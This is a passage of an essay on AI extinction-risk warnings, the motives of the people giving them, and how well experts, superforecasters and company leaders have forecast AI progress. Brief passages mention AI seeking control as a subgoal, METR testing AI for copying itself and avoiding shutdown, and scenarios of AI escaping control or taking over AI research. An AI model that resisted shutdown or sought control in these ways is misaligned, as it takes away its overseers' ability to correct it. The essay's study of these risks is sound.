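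One of the most widely read warnings so far, however, came from a little-known researcher, Jacob Coxon. Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years on the initial training of language models at OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* adds that Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low but worries about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself.

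These posts spread because of where their authors worked. Coxon overstated his case when he wrote that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, since many of them don't. He also said that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. Russell had said something similar about senior academics by 2015. Outsiders can't check either claim, though both men were well placed to hear what these people said in private.

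### Insiders who disagree

LeCun is the most prominent sceptic among the field's pioneers. Besides his technical case against language models, he argues that a wish to dominate is not part of intelligence. In his view, evolution gave people that wish because they are social animals, and engineers can leave it out of a machine and build in limits on what the machine does. He expects them to improve those limits over time, as they did with the safety of jet engines. Hinton's point about subgoals is a reply to the argument about dominance, because a machine might seek control as a means to something else without wishing to dominate. It does not refute the argument about limits. But engineers can improve the limits gradually only if the early failures are small enough to recover from.

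Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team and later led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, wrote a letter in June 2023 titled *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* He said that he respected some of the scientists who had signed the extinction statement, but could not see how AI would cause extinction. He has also argued that slowing AI down has dangers too, because AI will help people deal with pandemics, climate change and asteroids. This is a serious objection to a long pause, but a weaker one to safety research, which doesn't have to delay those benefits.

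Researchers who study present harms object for a different reason. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, thinks talk of extinction draws attention away from people companies are already hurting and makes the companies' products look more powerful than they are.

Some worried researchers have tried to explain this disagreement by examining the sceptics. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) compares doubt about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism, looks for its root causes, and suggests ways to reduce it among AI researchers. This approach has the same weakness as Calo's explanation of the worriers, which is that someone must show that a belief is false before explaining why people might mistakenly hold it.

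### Whether the warnings are self-interested

Calo responded to the extinction statement in Undark in 2023. He acknowledged that hundreds of signers had identified themselves as AI scientists, wrote that some were his mentors and friends, and thought most of them were sincere. But he suspected that commercial motives were also at work, because warning about a distant danger is easier for a company than dealing with bias, surveillance and lost jobs. He also wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing," since a technology that could end the world must be powerful.

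In 2017 Calo gave the lack of experience behind the warnings as a reason to doubt them, and now he gave the signers' closeness to the industry. Either reason can be fair in a particular case, but together they rule out almost everyone who could give a warning. He also repeated that there was "no obvious path" from existing models to an AI that could form a hostile intent or escape control. This objection is better because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives and people can test it against evidence.

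The suspicion about motives has some support. Hubinger's post appeared a few weeks before a planned share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and critics called the post fear marketing. Calo pointed out that Altman signed the extinction statement and also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if European rules became too burdensome. Common limits like those Altman and Brockman propose could also benefit the leading companies by making it harder for rivals to overtake them.

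The timing of some warnings suggests that marketing doesn't fully explain them. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Some of those giving warnings have also made sacrifices. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 at "a real competitive cost". Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. A delay hurts a company less if its main rival is delaying too, but a company would hardly need to delay training for marketing alone.

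Sceptics have interests as well. Bengio's 2015 remark about investors and students shows what the field stood to lose if the public became frightened. The leaders of other AI companies signed the 2023 statement, but Meta's did not. LeCun was then Meta's chief AI scientist, and strict rules would have threatened its policy of releasing models for anyone to use. He now runs a company developing an alternative to language models. Ng runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups. These interests don't show that the sceptics are insincere, but they do mean that an argument from motives can't settle the matter for either side.

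### What a speaker's background can show

A speaker's background matters when listeners have to take their word for something. Most people can't check how Hubinger reached his figure of 10 per cent, so they have to rely on his judgment. Axios points out that people inside a laboratory may use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

A simple calculation shows how much an expert's motive should matter. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and that an expert would give a warning with probability 60 per cent if it were and 30 per cent if it weren't. Hearing the warning doubles the odds and raises the listener's estimate to about 9.5 per cent. If the expert has shares in an AI company and would give the warning with probability 50 per cent even if AI weren't dangerous, the estimate rises only to about 5.9 per cent. If the expert would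 give the warning either way, the estimate stays at 5 per cent. A motive can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

The number of signatures matters less than it seems, for a related reason. Ten independent warnings like the first would multiply the odds by about a thousand, but if all ten people got the idea from the same book or forum, their warnings might together count for little more than one. This is the most important consequence of Ahmed and colleagues' work, and it makes Bengio's and Hinton's changes of mind stronger evidence than another hundred signatures from the same community. The same applies to sceptics who repeat one another's reassurances.

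People can examine the steps of an argument without trusting the person who made it. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on whether designing better machines is an intellectual task that a machine could do, and on whether each improvement makes the next one easy enough, not on Good's career. Dafoe and Russell made a similar point in their reply to Etzioni, where they attributed the impact of Bostrom's book to its clear explanation rather than its surveys of experts. Bostrom's lack of experience is a good reason to look for technical mistakes in his argument, but a critic who thinks he made one should be able to point to it.

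## Whether people in the field forecast AI better

Calo's distinction between insiders and outsiders is useful only if working in AI makes people better at predicting how it will develop. Brooks's record is too limited to show whether it does, because it covers one person's forecasts, mostly about robots. Since 2022, however, several groups have collected dated forecasts from hundreds of people inside and outside the field, and some of the predicted dates have passed.

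### A tournament on human extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for it. Roughly half were experts on threats to humanity, including about 30 on AI. The rest were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests, mostly on questions about politics and economics over a year or two. Superforecasters usually have no special knowledge of the subject they are forecasting.

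Participants made forecasts alone and then revised them in teams, with prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay winners, so they used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions. Each person also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored highest.

The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The organisers defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Hadshar reports that the better people were at predicting other participants' forecasts, a test called reciprocal scoring, the lower they put the risk. That would favour the superforecasters if that skill carries over to predicting events, but they were better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters,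 not at predicting the experts.

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain little of the gap between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates of extinction risk. In a later questionnaire, participants had to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the experts' from 2 to 6 per cent, so the experts' estimate was still six times as high, down from about nine times.

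Four months of discussion changed few minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because no result would embarrass them in their lifetimes. Those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the long run, and they overestimated how worried other people were. The format may also have been at fault. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, complained that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions.

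The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and only one subject, AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading, calls and written debate between 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts. The sceptics' median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention after GPT-4.

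Both groups gave AI about a 90 per cent chance of outperforming people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to displace people as the main force in the world by 2045, and the median sceptic expected it by 2450. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group thought of what happened to large mammals when people arrived on their continents. Nobody can work out which is the better starting point just from knowing how to train a neural network.

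The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between them.

The 2022 tournament mainly compared general forecasters with "experts" who specialised in catastrophe, some of whom Calo would have called outsiders. McCluskey, who met only some of the participants, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. A participant from the opposite camp, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, thought most of the worried people understood machine learning only superficially. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42 per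 cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half the experts also dropped out.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's questions. The table shows how much probability each group had given to what happened in AI, according to its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

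| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more on all four questions. If the questions were independent, the experts' higher probabilities would favour them by about 65 to 1. But faster progress in language models drove all four results, so together they are little stronger evidence than a single question, which would favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

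The climate questions give a reason to doubt that the experts' lead on AI came from insight. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, nearly twice the superforecasters' figure, and the true amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both subjects, so they were more accurate on AI, which advanced quickly, but less accurate on climate technology. Perhaps people tend to be hopeful about the field they choose, regardless of what they know about it.

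The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but the typical member of either group did no better than a simple program that extended the existing trend.

Earlier contests gave similar but less clear results. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, superforecasters underestimated progress the most, and in the second year machine learning researchers improved while the superforecasters didn't. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the experts were further off than the forecasters. Both report that nearly everyone underestimated progress.

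### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, tests Calo's idea better because it includes many people who build AI. Its members have made forecasts every month since June 2025. At launch, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, as well as 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

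The computer scientists and industry staff predicted much the same future as the economists and policy specialists. The institute compared the expert groups in pairs on every relevant question and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20. Most of the economists and policy specialists study AI or its effects and may read the same papers, so they were not ordinary outsiders. Even so, if building AI systems gave people a distinctive view of where AI was going, these comparisons should have shown it.

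Differences between individuals were much larger. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81 per cent and another quarter 30 per cent or less. AI did help to solve one in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The median expert also expected driverless cars to provide 20 per cent of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27 per cent in late 2024, and AI to assist with 18 per cent of working hours. The public expected 12 and 10 per cent.

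The panel's best-known result was wrong as first published. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for 2030, and announced that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23 per cent chance. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, showed that the institute had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario was.

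A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. Suppose one panellist is certain that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that only a tenth will choose it and a 20 per cent chance that three quarters will. Both answer 23 per cent, but only the second thinks most of the panel might choose it.

Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. He pointed out that asking about the panel's later opinion lets the institute reward good forecasts even when the outcome is a matter of judgement. By early December the institute had corrected the wording in the report and its announcement.

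Bouchard also objected that the "slow" scenario included too much progress to be called slow. In it, AI could do about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Even someone who expected almost no progress had to choose this scenario, and its label may have led others to forecast faster progress. Murphy replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The household robots still look ambitious, but the programming no longer does, given how quickly METR's time horizons have grown.

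### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from early 2025 onwards with what had happened by October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

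| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
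| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's two test forecasts were higher than most people's, so the typical expert or superforecaster missed by more. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, struck many readers as far too fast. Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of its pace, although its revenue figure was too low.

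AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve something like a Millennium problem in about 2054. The respondents were insiders by Calo's test, but their median forecast was 28 years too late. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

He took most of the forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he had joined in August 2025, and from his own article arguing that AGI might well arrive by 2030. He added *AI 2027*, the researcher survey and public statements by company leaders, so the forecasts were not a random sample. He had also been accused of believing the industry's hype, which gave him a reason to welcome evidence that the hype was too modest, though he did publish the forecasts he got wrong.

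The timing also creates a bias. In October 2026, a forecast for December could already be shown to be too low if AI had passed it, but it could not yet be shown to be too high. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, for example, may turn out to be an overestimate. Forecasters also didn't underestimate everything. Most had predicted little effect on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

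His rule for company leaders is that whatever they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18. That delay is at most a year, but it can triple the predicted time, and at the same ratio something promised in five years could take 15. The rule is also lenient toward the boldest leaders. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025. Tripling that time would give him until the end of 2027.

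Company leaders' good forecasting record may come more from information than from judgement. They see models months before the public does, and they decide how much to spend on the next ones. An engineer at a university has neither advantage, so the leaders' record is much stronger evidence for listening to people inside a few companies than for trusting experience in AI generally.

### Early and late dates, similar accuracy

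At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to predict the year's progress in AI, and Epoch AI analysed the 421 replies. Nearly three quarters of respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far sooner than researchers in the large surveys did.

| Measure | Start of 2025 | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
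|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; skilled human = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

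The forecasts of test scores were good, unlike those in the 2022 tournament. But some starting figures were already out of date. OpenAI's o3 had raised the FrontierMath score to 24 per cent, which made the later score of 40 per cent easier to foresee.

People who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the year's test results slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still give a late date for HLMI, because they think the tests have little to do with replacing a human worker. Epoch's example is Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. He differs from Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, largely over what benchmark scores mean.

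A result is evidence for one view over another only if it was more likely under that view. If Erdil and Lifland both thought that the FrontierMath score would probably reach 40 per cent, the actual score of 40.7 per cent is no evidence of which of them is right about AGI. Similarly, tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 scored questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought human extinction was.

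Short-run results can still refute a long-run view that includes a short-run prediction. Anyone who expected AGI to be far off because language models were about to stop improving has lost that reason. But 90 per cent of the respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so few of them gave a very late date, and the survey can't show how people who think general intelligence is a century away would have done.

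Revenue should be a better guide than test scores to which of the two camps is right, because customers pay for useful work. It grew almost fivefold in 2025, faster than even this unusually optimistic group expected. This is some evidence against the view that high scores mean little in practice, although a company can earn a lot from tools that help workers but are not close to replacing them.

### Gary Marcus's predictions

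Gary Marcus's forecasts are a useful test of the sceptics because he knows the field and gives dates. He founded a machine learning company and sold it to Uber in 2016. By his own count, 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 were correct.

Most of the successes Marcus lists are predictions that something would not happen. AGI did not arrive, GPT-5 did not stop making things up, and no system did more than four of the tasks that he and Miles Brundage had drawn up for a bet. These predictions had some value when people like Musk were promising the opposite. But as with Brooks's "no earlier than" dates, anyone can do well by saying that dramatic things won't happen this year. Other predictions, such as whether GPT-5 would be "underwhelming", depend on who judges them, and Marcus judged these himself.

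Marcus did worse at predicting how fast AI would improve. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics. Marcus called this "pure fantasy", according to Todd, and about 15 months later AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

Marcus's predictions for 2026 were more varied. He wrote that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, which few people would dispute for 2026. He expected humanoid household robots to be "all demo and very little product", and what Brooks found in July supports him. He also expected more work on world models, which LeCun's new company is doing. His prediction that people would remember 2025 as the peak of an AI bubble looks wrong so far. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had more than three times the revenue that they and xAI together had at the end of 2025. But a bubble can keep growing before it bursts, and revenue doesn't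 show that investors will get their money back.

At the end of 2025 Marcus also thought many people would agree that making models larger had reached diminishing returns. He may have been partly right about size, since Anthropic's Jared Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to better algorithms. But progress did not slow down. Knowing the weaknesses of one method helped Marcus predict what would go wrong with products much more than it helped him predict how quickly other people would work around those weaknesses.

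### The certainty trough

Brooks suggested that people who build things are less easily carried away than people who only hear about them. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed a related but different idea in *Inventing Accuracy*, his 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who worked on guidance were fairly unsure how accurate the missiles were, because they knew how many assumptions lay behind the official figures. Officials who relied on the missiles without designing them were the most confident. Uncertainty was high again among people further from the work, such as opponents of the missiles and supporters of bombers. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the confident group in the middle forms a dip, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

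O'Donovan and colleagues use this idea to argue for caution about assessments of AI from people with a political or financial stake in it. If the trough exists in AI, the most confident people should be those one step from the research, such as investors and executives, and perhaps also commentators who read the papers but have never trained a model. Calo describes no such middle group, only outsiders and the experts who know better.

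However, confidence is not the same as accuracy. In Todd's comparison, the company leaders, who are mostly one step removed from the research, made the forecasts closest to what happened. Researchers' doubts can also mislead them, because someone who works on a model's failures every day may not notice how quickly colleagues elsewhere are fixing other failures.

MacKenzie was also writing about whether an existing machine worked as its makers claimed, whereas a forecast of AGI concerns a machine nobody has built. To look for a trough in AI timelines, one would have to ask people at different distances from the research for a range of dates and compare the widths. The expert panel's group medians can't show this, because a very confident group and a very unsure one can have the same median.

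### Which kinds of knowledge a timeline needs

Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, distinguish two kinds of expertise that Calo's test of work experience treats as one. People with *contributory* expertise can do the science, while people with *interactional* expertise cannot do it but can discuss it competently with those who do. Collins acquired interactional expertise by spending decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. In 2006 he answered a set of technical questions, and physicists who compared his answers with a specialist's could not reliably tell which were his.

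By this standard, Bostrom's lack of work experience doesn't show that he misunderstood the field. To judge that, one would have to find out whether researchers who talk to him notice mistakes. Conversely, Field found that many people who are highly skilled in machine learning have had little contact with the main ideas of AI safety. They can contribute to machine learning without being able to discuss AI safety.

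Contributory expertise is most useful for judging what present systems can do and why they fail. A forecaster without it may take a company's demonstration at face value. But a timeline also depends on how fast the systems are improving, and anyone can read a published trend. In the 2022 tournament, a program that only extended past trends did at least as well as the typical expert.

The hardest part of forecasting AI is judging how far its measured abilities are from the full range of human work, which requires knowledge of the work as well as of AI. Superforecasters have that knowledge about forecasting, and they predicted the earliest date for automating it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives their median date for AI to beat them on a test called ForecastBench as 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. The Forecasting Research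 Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models were statistically level with them by July 2026. But knowing the work doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. Few people know mathematics better than Terence Tao, whose guess about the Riemann hypothesis was out by more than 20 years.

Nobody has contributory expertise in building AGI, because nobody has built it, and no single profession covers everything else a timeline requires. Combining people's judgements may therefore improve forecasts more than choosing the right profession to ask. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. But the median can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, and in 2022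 nearly everyone underestimated language models.
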